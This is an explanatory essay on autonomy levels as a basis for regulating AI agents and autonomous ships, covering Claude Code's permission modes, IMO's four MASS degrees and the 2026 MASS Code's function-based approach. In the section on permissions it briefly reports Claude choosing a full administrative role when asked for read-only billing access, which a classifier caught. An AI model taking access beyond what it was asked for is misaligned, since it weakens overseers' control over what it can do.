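# Autonomy levels and the regulation of AI agents

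## What an autonomy level is and what a regulator would want from it

An autonomy level is a numbered or named class of automated systems, defined by how human and machine divide control. The levels usually range from full human control to full machine control. Engineers have drawn up such scales since the 1970s, and regulators and lawmakers have used some of them. The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, sorted ships into four degrees of autonomy when it reviewed its rules between 2018 and 2021, and lawmakers have adopted the six levels of driving automation that engineers use for cars. Researchers now propose similar levels for AI agents, and people disagree about whether regulators should adopt them.

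Claude Code is a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. When a developer types a request, it reads the project, writes code and runs commands on the developer's own computer. Anthropic says that in Manual mode, Claude Code asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. The developer sees the pending action and a few options, and nothing happens until they choose one. Such an agent is human-gated, meaning it must get a human's approval before an action takes effect.

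A regulator who hears "human-gated" learns that a person had the chance to refuse. That is worth knowing, but it leaves out which files and accounts the agent can reach, and whether the person reads the prompts. It may also be out of date within seconds, because pressing Shift+Tab takes the session into another mode. In auto mode a second AI model, a classifier, checks actions in the developer's place. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that switch for individual and team plans in August, and auto mode has since become the usual start for interactive sessions on every plan. (The settings file still lists Manual mode under the name "default".)

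### The basic terms

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions through software tools, whereas a plain chatbot only answers. There is no standard definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two companies' wordings. OpenAI describes systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic emphasizes a language model that directs its own processes and tool use. Claude Code in Manual mode easily fits Anthropic's wording but only loosely fits OpenAI's, since an agent that waits for permission is not very independent. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* requires only "a degree of autonomy", which is broad enough to cover both wordings.

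*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without its user's involvement. The "user" can be another AI agent, though, so a class in which the user approves each step doesn't guarantee that any human is involved. A regulator who wants human involvement has to require it explicitly.

A supervised agent acts by itself while a human watches and can step in. If the human does nothing, it carries on, whereas a human-gated agent stops. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents from public information and found that users of some of them, including Perplexity's Comet browser, cannot easily intervene between sending a request and getting the result. Those agents aren't supervised in this sense, even if the user watches closely.

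Auto mode in Claude Code is harder to classify. When a developer is at the keyboard, ready to interrupt, the agent has human supervision as well as an automated check. The self-driving company Nuro uses the same mode for research agents that work overnight, when presumably nobody is watching. The software is identical in both cases, so the agent's class depends partly on how people supervise it.

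### Where the levels came from

Autonomy levels are usually traced to a 1978 report on underwater robots, Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. Divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, and remotely operated arms were clumsy, so engineers wanted a computer to take over short stretches of the work. In one system at MIT, an operator could program an arm to take a nut off a bolt, let the computer repeat the job, and take back control by pulling on a stick. Sheridan and Verplank described ten levels of dividing such work between a human and a computer.

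At level 1 the human does the whole job until handing it to the computer to carry out. At level 5 the computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves, which is what "human-gated" means today. At level 6 it selects an action and tells the human in time to stop it, which is close to "supervised". At level 10 the computer does the job if it decides the job should be done, and tells the human only if it decides the human should know.

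The scale combines different measures in a single sequence of levels. From level 7 upwards the computer does the whole job, and the levels differ mostly in how much it reports afterwards. This hardly mattered for two engineers laying out design options, but it matters more if someone wants to base a legal duty on the difference between levels 7 and 8. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published descriptions more seriously than expected.

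That same year, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided a system's task into gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and acting. Each of these four stages can have its own level of automation. Claude Code in Manual mode, for example, reads the project files, works out what is wrong and picks a fix without asking, and waits for a human only before acting. "Human-gated" accurately describes that last stage but overstates human control over the whole agent, because the agent has already framed the problem and chosen the answer by the time the developer sees a prompt. Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes what the human does as well as replacing some of it, so the person who approves a command has a different job from the person who used to type it.

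### Four jobs for a level

People who propose levels often want different things from them.

A regulator could use autonomy levels in four ways. The most modest is as a shared vocabulary. *A Survey of Data Agents* (2025) sorts agents that work with databases and datasets into levels from L0 to L5, because researchers had been using "data agent" for very different systems. The second is to trigger a duty, so that some rule applies above a certain level. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for organisations that build their own agents, takes a similar approach and calls for more rigorous controls as the level rises. The third is to determine whether the user, the operator or the manufacturer is liable for harm. The fourth is as a label for the public, like the energy rating on a fridge. The autonomy certificates that Feng and colleagues suggest come closest to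 this. An outside body would vouch for how an agent behaves, although the certificates are meant more for other developers and other agents than for consumers.

A scheme can do one of these jobs well and another badly. Researchers who use the levels as vocabulary can work with imprecise boundaries. Staufer and colleagues, for example, place OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent somewhere between the second and fourth of five levels. But if a statute applied from level 3 upward, that range would leave it unclear whether ChatGPT Agent was covered. A company with good lawyers would argue that its product was not, and would probably design it to fall just below the threshold. To decide liability, a court needs to know what happened in one session at one moment, whereas a product's level describes how its makers meant it to run. A public label has to warn about the most dangerous thing a buyer might do with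 the product, even if most buyers never do it.

The jobs are also easy to confuse with one another. *A Survey of Data Agents* bases its vocabulary on the transfer of "dominance and responsibility" from human to agent. That wording is harmless for sorting research papers, but a reader could easily take "responsibility" in the legal sense, and no court or legislature has transferred legal responsibility to an agent.

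### Five tests

Five questions help to judge any scheme of levels, whichever job it has.

1. Can people assign it reliably? ChatGPT runs from ordinary chat, at the lowest level, to "deep research", which Staufer and colleagues put anywhere from the third level to the fifth, so two honest assessors could give the product different numbers.
2. Does it stay put? The same version of Claude Code starts in auto mode for most customers and in Manual mode for organisations that use its configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, and either group can usually switch with a keystroke.
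3. Does it track risk? An agent that sorts holiday photos unwatched sits on a higher level than one that asks before each bank transfer, and few people would call it the more dangerous of the two.
4. Does it say who answers for harm? If a developer approves a command that wipes a customer's database, "human-gated" settles that a person said yes and leaves open whether the developer, the employer or the maker of the agent pays.
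5. Do people behave as it assumes? Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic, which could mean that nearly all the commands are harmless or that hardly anyone reads them.

A scheme doesn't need to pass all five tests. One used as vocabulary can fail the fourth, and one used in a record-keeping rule can probably fail the fifth. A scheme that allocates liability must pass nearly all of them.

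### What else the risk depends on

The third test is hard to pass because the level is only one of the things that make an agent dangerous.

One of the others is permissions: the data, tools, accounts and spending that an agent can reach. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that runs all day in the background without supervision but can use only a calculator. It is highly autonomous and can do very little damage. An agent that has many tools but stops to ask its user for guidance is less autonomous and potentially much more harmful. Developers already treat autonomy and permissions as separate settings. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, part of the documentation for its coding agent Codex, distinguishes the sandbox, which limits what the agent can touch, from the approval policy, which sets when it must ask. A user can let Codex work without asking in a small, closed workspace, or give it access to the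 whole machine and rely on approval prompts. The first arrangement may well be safer, even though its autonomy level is higher, because the sandbox still limits the agent when the user stops paying attention.

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) gives each dimension its own five levels. It points out that laws such as the EU's data-protection regulation and AI Act already limit both, by restricting which data and systems an agent may access and by reserving certain decisions for humans. An agent's permissions can also grow during a task. Anthropic describes an internal case in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records and Claude selected a role with full administrative control of the account, a mismatch that a classifier caught.

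It also matters whether anyone can undo the action. When Anthropic graded flagged coding sessions for harm, its scale ran from 0, for fully reversible actions such as overwriting a scratch file, through 7, for damage such as deleting rows from a live database, to 10, for irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code. An agent can do any of these at any level of autonomy, but supervision is more useful when the action is reversible. A supervisor who notices a bad edit a minute late can restore the old file, but one who notices a leak a minute late cannot undo it. For irreversible actions, supervision is therefore a much weaker safeguard than prior approval, provided the approver actually reviews the action.

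The last factor is how many copies run. Suppose an agent does something destructive once in every 100,000 actions. A developer whose agent takes 200 actions a day would have an accident about once every 500 days. Ten thousand such developers would have about 20 accidents a day at the same autonomy level. The accidents may not be independent. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents in their index rely on three families of models (GPT, Claude and Gemini), so a fault in one family could turn up in many products in the same week.

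### The case for levels

There is still a strong case for levels. A level is short enough to use in a law. A legislature can write that any agent at level 4 or above must keep a log and have a working stop button, and a company's engineers, its insurer and a journalist will all roughly understand the sentence. A full account of permissions, reversibility and numbers would run to pages and differ for every customer. Levels also let outsiders compare products that have little else in common. Staufer and colleagues could estimate levels from public documents, even though 135 of the 240 safety entries in their index had no public information. Feng and colleagues point out that autonomy is a design decision, which may be the best argument for a regulator. A company may not know how to make its model more trustworthy by next month, but it can make the agent ask before it acts, so it is able to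 obey a rule about levels. The driving levels are a precedent, and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* cites them as proof that a scale can be the basis for both regulation and industry practice where safety is at stake. The OECD also imagines typologies that combine the level with an agent's adaptiveness, its domain and the scale of its impact, which would cover part of what the level misses.

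The case assumes that autonomy comes in degrees that can be ranked. Rødseth and Wennersberg (2023) reject this assumption for ships in *A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS*. They hold that autonomy is either present or absent, and that differences in what it covers and in the conditions where it is safe do not fit easily on a numeric scale.

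## The four degrees of ship autonomy, 2018 to 2021

Shipping is a good test of that objection because the International Maritime Organization (IMO) divided ships into four classes of autonomy and used the classes for one limited purpose. The IMO's safety treaties are written for ships with a crew on board. They require a plan for recovering people from the water, a clear view of the sea from the bridge, and certain information for the master. A ship with nobody on board cannot comply with some of these rules, and others make little sense for it.

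Nine states, including Norway, Japan and the United States, wrote in IMO's *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships Proposal for a regulatory scoping exercise* (2017) that it was unclear how existing rules applied to autonomous ships. They wanted IMO to identify the rules that prohibited unmanned operation, those that had no application without people on board, and those that permitted unmanned operation but might need changes to keep it safe. They wanted this done soon because they expected full commercial use within about a decade and thought that different rules in each country could make autonomous ships unmanageable to build and operate.

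The nine states were asking about unmanned ships, so all three of their groups depend on whether anyone is on board. They mentioned "different levels of automation" only to describe the range of ships that might count as autonomous. IMO added the four degrees in May 2018, when its Maritime Safety Committee worked out how to run the review. The review, called a regulatory scoping exercise, was a survey of which rules would need attention, to be done before anyone drafted new ones.

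### The four degrees

IMO's name for these vessels is maritime autonomous surface ship, or MASS. For the review, a MASS was a ship that can, to a varying degree, operate independently of human interaction. IMO published a first version of the four degrees in May 2018. The version in circular MSC.1/Circ.1638, which records the outcome of the review, comes to this:

| Degree | Name | Who controls the ship | Who is on board |
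|---|---|---|---|
| One | Ship with automated processes and decision support | Seafarers on board; some operations may run automatically, at times unsupervised | Seafarers, ready to take control |
| Two | Remotely controlled ship with seafarers on board | People at another location | Seafarers, available to take control and operate the ship's systems |
| Three | Remotely controlled ship without seafarers on board | People at another location | No seafarers |
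| Four | Fully autonomous ship | The ship's own operating system, which makes decisions and determines actions | Not stated |

The shorter 2018 wording allowed for some automated operations in Degree One but did not mention leaving them unsupervised. In Degree Two, it put seafarers on board without giving them a role. The later wording improved on this by making those seafarers the fallback, who act when the system can no longer continue. But it also broadened Degree One, which later caused problems.

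IMO warned that the degrees are not a hierarchy. As the table shows, they combine who controls the ship with who is on board. Degree Three differs from Degree Two in having no crew on board, while Degree Four differs from Degree Three in who controls the ship. A ship with a lower degree can therefore be more automated than one with a higher degree. For example, a Degree One ship might steer itself for hours while its officers do other things, whereas a person ashore might control a Degree Three ship's rudder and engine by hand for the whole trip.

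A second warning was that a ship could operate at more than one degree during a single voyage. It might leave harbour with its own officers in control (Degree One), cross open water under control from shore (Degree Two), and return to Degree One for the approach to the next port, with the same people on board throughout. The reviewers could consider each arrangement separately, but a certificate that classed such a ship as Degree Two would be wrong for part of every voyage.

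According to IMO's *Autonomous shipping*, the organization identified the degrees for its scoping exercise. They were not mandatory, and nobody had designed them for registering, insuring or inspecting ships.

Even for that purpose, the definitions were incomplete. Degree Four describes what the ship's operating system can do but does not specify whether anyone is on board or watching from shore. Suppose a computer handles an entire crossing while two seafarers rest below. The ship fits the definition of Degree Four, but it also fits Degree One if the seafarers count as ready to take control, so two careful people could place it at opposite ends of the list.

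### How the review worked

The work had two steps. In the first, member states that had volunteered to review particular treaties assessed how each provision would apply to a MASS. A provision could prevent MASS operations, permit them and need no action, permit them but need amending or clarifying (perhaps because it left a gap), or not apply to MASS at all.

In the second step, the reviewers decided how best to deal with what they had found. The first option was to interpret the existing text, or to use the clauses in many treaties that let a state accept an equivalent arrangement. The second was to amend the treaty, and the third was to write a new instrument (IMO's general word for a treaty, code or set of guidelines). The fourth was none of these. Reviewers could combine the first three.

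IMO tried the method on a few rules before applying it widely. One was a Load Lines Convention rule about information that the master must receive. On a Degree One ship, the rule works as it always has. On a Degree Two ship, someone at another location is in control, so it is unclear whether the information should go to that person or to the senior seafarer on board. A Degree Three ship has no seafarer on board to receive it, and a Degree Four ship may have no human in control anywhere. A lawyer might deal with Degrees Two and Three by reading "master" to include a person ashore, but Degree Four probably needs new text.

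Reviewers who check a rule against each degree separately find difficulties they would miss if they asked about "autonomous ships" in general. The four agreed scenarios also made the review practical for a large international body, because different states could review different treaties and compare their results. The working group that finished the review had delegations from 58 member states. The treaties included SOLAS (the main convention on safety at sea), the collision regulations, the conventions on training, on search and rescue and on tonnage, and separate codes for cargoes from grain to irradiated nuclear fuel.

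### What the answers depended on

The circular identifies 21 high-priority instruments and gives an answer for each degree under each one. Degrees Three and Four have the same answer for 18 of them. The exceptions are COLREG (the collision regulations) and the two training conventions, STCW for seafarers and STCW-F for fishing vessel crews. Degrees One and Two have different answers for all 21.

So once the crew had left the ship, the reviewers mostly chose the same kind of legal remedy whether a person ashore or a computer was making the decisions. A scale of autonomy ought to handle this comparison best, because the step from human to machine decisions is what most people mean by autonomy. The location of the people mattered more. The crew's presence isn't the whole explanation, since Degrees One and Two both have seafarers on board and still got different answers. They differ because control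 has moved ashore in Degree Two.

The three exceptions fit this reading fairly well. COLREG governs how ships avoid one another, and much of it depends on somebody keeping a look-out and judging what another vessel will do, so replacing that person with a computer naturally matters. The training conventions are about human qualifications, and a state can train and certify a remote operator but cannot do the same for a navigation computer.

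The pattern supports only a limited conclusion, because reviewers had just four options, or combinations of them, to cover a whole treaty or a whole chapter of one. Even if the answer for both Degree Three and Degree Four is a new instrument, the two kinds of ship could need very different rules within it. A remotely controlled ship needs a dependable communications link and an alert operator, while an autonomous ship needs evidence that its software can recognise a small fishing boat at night. A regulator would be seriously mistaken to conclude from the 18 matches that the two could share one set of technical requirements.

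The definition of Degree Four also did not settle who was on board or supervising the ship, so the reviewers had to make assumptions, which the circular lists. They assumed for some instruments that the ship had no crew on board, and for others that humans supervised it remotely. A fully autonomous ship with remote human supervision is already close to a Degree Three ship, so some of the 18 matches may reflect the reviewers' assumptions rather than what the treaties require. Comparing degrees within one treaty is still safer than comparing treaties, because both the text and the assumptions change from one treaty to another.

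The International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), whose members set technical standards for ships and survey them, had noticed the same thing before the review ended. In its February 2021 comments to the Maritime Safety Committee, IACS said that the volunteering states had developed their own assumptions and interpretations to help them do the work, and that opinions differed on the best remedy. For SOLAS and the instruments under it, the answers ranged over all four options. Some of that variation must come from real differences between chapters, such as those on fire safety and radio, but nobody could tell how much because different reviewers were picturing different ships.

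IMO's *Report of the Working Group* (2021) clarifies that the assumptions were made only for this review. That was sensible, but it also means that "Degree Four" had no fixed meaning outside the review.

### What the review achieved

The review ended in May 2021 and gave IMO its first systematic list of problems. IMO said the most urgent ones, which cut across several treaties, included the meaning of "master", "crew" and "responsible person" (especially in Degrees Three and Four), the requirements for a remote-control station, and whether a remote operator should count as a seafarer. The less urgent problems included rules that assume manual operations or alarms on the bridge, or that rely on people to fight fires, secure cargo and keep watch.

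The first item shows how little a ship's degree of autonomy settles about responsibility. A court can learn from "Degree Three" that the ship was controlled from another location, but not whether the master was the person at the console, that person's supervisor, or somebody who looked after several ships at once. IMO had to ask that question separately, and would have had to do so however it numbered the degrees.

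The other main result was the working group's preference for dealing with MASS in one new goal-based instrument, which would set out what a ship must achieve and leave room in how to achieve it. IACS had supported this approach, arguing that amending the chapters of SOLAS one at a time would be slow and hard to coordinate. It also argued that most of the world's fleet would remain conventional for a long time, and that large-scale amendments for a few autonomous ships could confuse everybody else. The Maritime Safety Committee agreed in April 2022 to develop a MASS Code, as IUMI's *Autonomous unmanned transports* (2026) records.

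The degrees probably improved the list of gaps, because reviewers had to consider remote control with a crew, remote control without one and full autonomy as separate cases. IMO also had to separate Degrees Three and Four before it could find that they mostly led to the same answer, which was itself a useful finding.

The review left out some important matters. Nobody had analysed the chapter of the STCW convention on watchkeeping, including the position of the person who keeps watch on the bridge, although that is one of the first jobs an autonomous ship would take over. The working group agreed that the chapter would need analysis later. Finland raised broader omissions: the use of data and artificial intelligence, how to validate and certify such systems, and a framework for accountability. The group accepted that these needed attention but could not include them in the outcome.

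These gaps all arose because the reviewers checked whether each existing rule suited a ship of a given degree, which is a poor way to find missing rules. The treaties had no chapter on testing machine-learning systems, so there was none for a reviewer to mark as unsuitable. The degrees didn't help either, because they describe who is in control but not how well the controller performs.

### Second thoughts about the degrees

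IMO treated its classification as open to revision. Several delegations wanted common terminology urgently because industry was inventing its own. The working group thought a complete glossary written in advance would rest on "vague assumptions", so it decided to develop most terms alongside the requirements. It agreed to address the broadest concepts first, namely the degrees of autonomy and the definition of MASS. The work plan that followed included considering whether either needed to change.

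IACS went further and suggested re-evaluating the degrees based on the functions or tasks that a ship carries out autonomously, and writing requirements for each function where a machine replaces a human or a remote operator replaces somebody on board. It also wanted any definition of autonomy to begin with how people and devices share four phases of a task, which are almost the same as the four stages that Parasuraman and colleagues separated in 2000.

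Suppose software keeps the look-out and steers a ship, while a crew of six handles the mooring lines, the engine and any fire. An engineer who has to approve the ship needs to know how good the look-out software is and who takes over if it fails. The engineer can't learn either from the label "Degree One", which would also apply to a ship whose only automation was an autopilot.

In July 2021 Japan, Russia, the United Arab Emirates and IACS turned these findings into a formal proposal to IMO (2021). They asked for a goal-based code and for guidelines that states could use in the meantime, and listed revising the definition of MASS and the degrees "as necessary". They expected the work to take six years.

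### How the labels spread to ordinary ships

While IMO was reconsidering the degrees, others had begun to use them. West P&I is one of the mutual insurers (P&I clubs) that cover shipowners against third-party claims. *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)* (Crossley, 2026), a notice sent to the club's members in May, reported that paperwork included questions about a vessel's "degree of autonomy", and that this was creating uncertainty about ships that nobody would call autonomous.

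Crossley traced much of the confusion to the wording of Degree One, which covers ships with automated processes and decision support and with seafarers on board. Many modern ships have both kinds of technology, since integrated bridge systems, engine-room automation and alarms are ordinary equipment. An owner who reads only the definition could reasonably enter "Degree One" for a conventional cargo ship.

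Crossley advised answering "Not applicable" for a ship with a full crew and no capability for remote control or autonomous navigation. The form should give a degree only if the ship has a clearly defined way of operating that involves remote control, intervention from shore, or autonomous decisions beyond the scope of normal shipboard systems. The test is whether automation reduces, replaces or relocates human control, regardless of how much equipment the ship carries.

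This is good advice, but it adds something that the definition of Degree One leaves out. The definition allows some operations to run unsupervised at times, so it already covers automation that does more than assist. Crossley reaches the sensible result by considering what IMO intended the degrees for. A clerk filling in a form from the definition has no particular reason to do the same, and might classify a ship differently from a clerk at another company with an identical ship.

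The form also lacks a level for ships without automation. The engineers' levels for cars include a level 0 for vehicles without driving automation, but IMO's list starts at Degree One. The review didn't need a zero, because its subject was MASS and conventional ships already had their rules. Degree One was broad, but that did no harm in the review either, since a reviewer who found that a rule already suited ships with decision-support systems could note this and move on. The declaration, however, goes to every ship, so ordinary vessels end up in the lowest autonomous class.

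The damage from declaring the wrong degree of autonomy may be modest. Crossley warned of inconsistent declarations and misunderstandings about what a vessel can do, but did not report any accident or refused claim. The large P&I clubs share claims through an arrangement called pooling, and Hill Dickinson's *International Group confirms pooling arrangements for autonomous vessels* explains that claims arising from MASS are eligible at every level of autonomy, subject to normal underwriting and compliance with the rules. An owner who wrongly enters "Degree One" does not lose access to the pool for that reason alone.

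The labels are still in use, however. BIMCO's *Autonomous Ships*, a page from the shipowners' association, lists the degrees with the warning that they are not in hierarchical order. NNPC Marine's *IMO adopts historic MASS Code* omits that warning. It attributes four levels of autonomy to the code that IMO adopted in May 2026, "ranging from" systems that support the crew to fully autonomous ships, which turns a list that IMO had refused to rank into a scale.

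## How the 2026 code for autonomous ships replaced degrees with functions

IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, adopted in May 2026 as the annex to resolution MSC.595(111), does not mention Degrees One to Four in its definitions, chapters or certificate forms. The only trace of the four degrees is in the definition of a MASS, where IMO kept the phrase "to a varying degree" from the scoping exercise without attaching a scale to it.

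The code covers cargo ships and adds to the existing treaties, so an autonomous ship must still comply with SOLAS. A flag state (the country that registers the ship) applies the code where it finds that complying with the older rules would be impracticable or insufficient. The code is voluntary for now, so it binds a ship only if the flag state chooses to apply it.

### The function as the unit of regulation

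IMO built the code around functions, which are tasks or groups of tasks that a ship needs in order to operate, such as navigation, fire detection or mooring. A function is autonomous if somebody has verified that its equipment can determine what to do without human intervention under specified conditions. It is remotely operated if it is controlled from outside the ship. The code applies to each autonomous or remotely operated function, even when people on board handle all the others. A fully crewed ship with an autonomous look-out therefore needs approval for the look-out, while the ordinary rules still apply to its crew's firefighting.

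The definitions also divide control into the four stages that Parasuraman and colleagues separated in 2000, much as IACS had suggested.

Navigation has four sub-functions: planning the voyage, keeping aware of the situation, avoiding collisions and groundings, and following the route. Any of them can be autonomous or remotely operated while the crew does the rest, and the ship has to meet the requirements only for those the crew hands over. The human role can also differ between them. Software may draw up the voyage plan, but IMO does not want it to use or change a plan until the master has approved it. Planning is therefore human-gated even on a highly automated ship, whereas a human might only supervise route-following, and a single number for the ship could not express both.

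The code also addresses the confusion over Degree One and conventional ships. IMO explains in the preamble that enhanced automation does not make a ship a MASS. The ship must use autonomous or remotely operated technology "augmenting or replacing" functions that the crew would otherwise perform. "Augmenting" arguably covers an ordinary autopilot, but an autopilot of that kind already complies with SOLAS, so a flag state would have no reason to apply the code to it.

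### What the applicant has to describe

A company that wants approval first writes a concept of operations, which describes the ship, its purpose, its autonomous and remote functions, the people involved and the limits on all of these. The flag state uses this document at every later step.

The code has two terms for limits. An operational design domain applies to one system or function. A camera-based look-out, for instance, might work only when visibility exceeds a mile and waves are below three metres. The operational envelope applies to the whole ship, including its crew and any control centre ashore.

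The difference matters when something goes wrong. If fog takes the cameras outside their design domain but an officer can take over the look-out, the ship is still within its envelope, and IMO calls this a degraded state. If nobody can take over, the ship leaves its envelope and has to enter a fallback state that the company has defined and assessed in advance, such as slowing down and holding its position. A fallback state must not create an intolerable risk, but it does not have to be the safest state possible. If the fallback also fails, the company turns to its contingency plans.

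A mode of operation is the condition under which the ship's functions run: autonomous or remote, with or without people on board. A ship may change mode from one phase of a voyage to the next, and the concept of operations has to set out the procedure and criteria for each change. Paragraph 8.6.2 lists five things that the description of a mode should identify:

1. which functions are autonomous or remotely operated;
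2. how the company divides those functions among humans and software;
3. how somebody or something supervises each function, and who or what that is;
4. whether these people and programs are on board or elsewhere;
5. which other systems and staff take part.

The old degrees squeezed the second and fourth items into one label and mostly left out the third.

### Rules that hold in every mode

However a company arranges its functions, a human master is responsible for the ship in every mode and must have the means to intervene (8.7.3). The master must be on board if anyone else is, but may otherwise work from a control centre. Several masters can take turns during a voyage, with only one responsible at any moment. These rules settle much of the meaning of "master", which was among the most urgent problems identified in the scoping exercise. They do not settle who pays for a collision, because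 the master's responsibility for safe operation is separate from civil liability.

The crew and remote operators who manage the ship should always be "able and prepared" to take over its autonomous functions without putting the task at risk (8.7.2), because, in IMO's view, operating a ship without any human interaction has limitations. The crew and operators should have ample time and enough information to understand the situation and assume control (8.7.4). The code doesn't define "ample" in seconds or minutes, so each company has to justify its own figure.

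These rules rely on operators staying alert. An operator who has watched an empty sea for five hours may be able to take over but slow to notice the need, a problem that also affects drivers of automated cars. IMO wants companies to design watchkeeping so that people stay attentive, but leaves the companies to work out how.

Approval under the code also depends on conditions outside the ship. In one example from the code, a flag state has approved a control centre whose operators look after one ship, and the company then gives them a second. According to paragraph 6.4.2, the flag state may need to review the assumptions behind the approval. The first ship would have kept the same degree, since its software, crew and route are unchanged. But its operators may take longer to respond to it now that they have another ship to look after.

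The company has to repeat only the affected part of its risk assessment, and the flag state decides how much work that involves. A software update that may affect a system's security or stability can also require an extra survey. Most schemes of levels struggle when a product changes after classification, but under the code the description is expected to change, and a change is grounds for reassessment.

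### One voyage, phase by phase

Consider an invented container ship with a crew of six and a control centre ashore. IMO provides a form, attached to the ship's safety certificate, that records each function for each phase of the voyage. For two of this ship's functions, it might contain the following:

| Voyage phase | Function | Who performs it, and where | Who supervises it, and where |
|---|---|---|---|
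| Leaving port | Collision avoidance | Officer, on the bridge | Master, on board |
| Leaving port | Engine control | Software, on board | Engineer, on board |
| Coastal waters | Collision avoidance | Remote operator, ashore | Master, on board |
| Coastal waters | Engine control | Software, on board | Engineer, on board |
| Open sea at night | Collision avoidance | Software, on board | Remote operator, ashore |
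| Open sea at night | Engine control | Software, on board | Remote operator, ashore |

An official who had to give this ship a single degree would probably choose Two, because people ashore control it for part of the voyage and seafarers are on board. That label would not show that no human steers for hours at sea, or that software runs the engine from the start, even while an officer takes the ship out of port by hand. It would also not show that engine supervision changes at night. The engine software is the same as in the afternoon, but if a fuel pump fails at 3 a.m., the person supervising it is ashore and everyone who could repair the pump may be asleep.

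Now suppose fog comes down. The look-out cameras approach the limit of their design domain, and the system alerts the remote operator, who takes over collision avoidance using the ship's radar. The ship is in a degraded state but still within its envelope, because the company planned for this. Then the satellite link begins to fail, and control has to pass to an officer on the bridge. The code requires that only one place can control the ship at a time, that both places show which one has control, and that control is never interrupted during the handover. If the officer cannot get to the bridge in time, the ship enters its fallback state.

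An inspector could learn none of this from the label "Degree Two". But the form records only what the company planned. An investigator who wants to know who was steering at 3.10 a.m. needs the ship's data log, which should allow a complete reconstruction of events, including automated decisions. The IMO requires the data to be stored for at least 30 days, which seems short for incidents that lead to court cases.

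### Present or absent?

The code fits well with Rødseth and Wennersberg's view that autonomy is either present or absent. They define a process as autonomous if people can trust the automation to control it without human assistance under certain conditions. Such trust is either justified or not, so autonomy defined this way has no degrees.

Their example is a ship's autopilot, which does the same job in three situations but is autonomous in only two of them. When the operator knows there is nothing to hit for a sufficient time ahead, the autopilot can keep the ship safe by itself, so it is autonomous. In waters with obstacles, somebody has to keep checking that the course is still safe, so the autopilot is only automatic. Connecting it to an anti-collision radar that raises the alarm early enough makes it autonomous again in those waters.

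"Early enough" is the important part, and Rødseth and Wennersberg turn it into a criterion with two times. One is how far ahead the automation can reliably predict that it will not need the operator (T_DL, the minimum deadline). The other is the longest the operator may need to understand the situation and take control safely (T_MR, the maximum response time, or takeover time). An operator can safely leave the ship to the automation only when

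T_DL > T_MR.

They think an operator in a control centre would very likely need less than a minute to take over. They suggest 20 minutes for a crew asleep at night with nobody ashore as a backup. On this account, whether the crew is on board matters only because it affects the takeover time, whereas IMO's degrees had made it part of the definition.

For example, two ships that meet head-on at 15 knots each close at half a nautical mile a minute. The automation must therefore detect the other ship at least half a mile away to alert the control-centre operator in time, or ten miles away to alert a sleeping crew, plus the room needed to turn. If it can reliably detect ships at six miles, it gives 12 minutes' warning. The same software therefore allows the ship to sail autonomously while the operator ashore is on duty, but not when the operator has gone home and the crew is asleep.

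This is a strong argument against giving levels to whole ships, or even to pieces of equipment, because the answer depends on the software, the people and the sea together. It is a weaker argument against grading autonomy at all, because both times in the criterion vary continuously. If an operator needs one minute, a ship with 12 minutes' warning passes with 11 minutes to spare, and a ship with 65 seconds' warning passes with five seconds to spare. A regulator would want to know that margin and could rank ships by it. Someone also has to decide how often a prediction must be right to count as reliable, which is also a matter of degree.

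Rødseth and Wennersberg also end up with something like levels, in the form of three modes of cooperation. In the first, the operator is in control and must be able to act immediately. In the second, the automation can steer but needs continuous attention. In the third, the automation is safely in control and will call the operator in time. Full autonomy would be a fourth mode, though they consider it unlikely for ships. They concede that a critic could find nothing fundamentally new in their definitions, but defend them as a clearer way of stating what the automation and the operators each have to do. That seems right, and their modes are better than most levels because each has a testable condition and describes how a ship is operating at a given time rather than classifying the ship itself.

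The figure for the control centre needs more evidence, because it is an opinion drawn partly from experiments in which seven seconds seemed enough for people to take over an automated car. A driver is already in the car and facing the road, but an operator ashore, who is assumed to look after as many as six ships, first has to work out which ship is in trouble and what is around it. If this takes three minutes, a ship with two minutes' warning fails the test it seemed to pass. IMO did not adopt the formula or either figure, but it did include an alert for when a critical system "exceeds or is about to exceed" its design domain, which also aims to warn people before the limit.

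### Does required oversight contradict autonomy?

Friedman (2026), a specialist in the law of the sea, argues in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* that the code undermines its central term, autonomy, by defining it as operation without human intervention and then requiring human oversight and control. Friedman doubts that a completely autonomous function could exist in practice under these rules, and notes that the code acknowledges the tension without resolving it.

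Friedman worked from the draft that went to the May session. The adopted definition of "autonomous" covers processes and equipment, and only "under specified conditions". On that reading, most of the contradiction disappears for a single function. An emergency stop button in a passenger lift doesn't mean that a person is operating the lift. Similarly, a collision-avoidance system can decide when to turn while a human keeps the power to overrule it.

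The objection is stronger for the ship as a whole. A MASS can by definition operate independently of human interaction to some degree, yet people must always be ready to take over. This requirement rules out the purest version of the old Degree Four, a ship that nobody is prepared to take over. That may not be a defect. Rødseth and Wennersberg give several reasons why owners would not want such a ship, including that it is valuable property and that they will sometimes need to change its instructions. The industry already uses "autonomous" loosely. Kasimatis's *What IMO’s MASS Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea*, written for the classification society DNV, describes the container ship *Yara Birkeland* as autonomous and reports that it has operated under human supervision since 2022.

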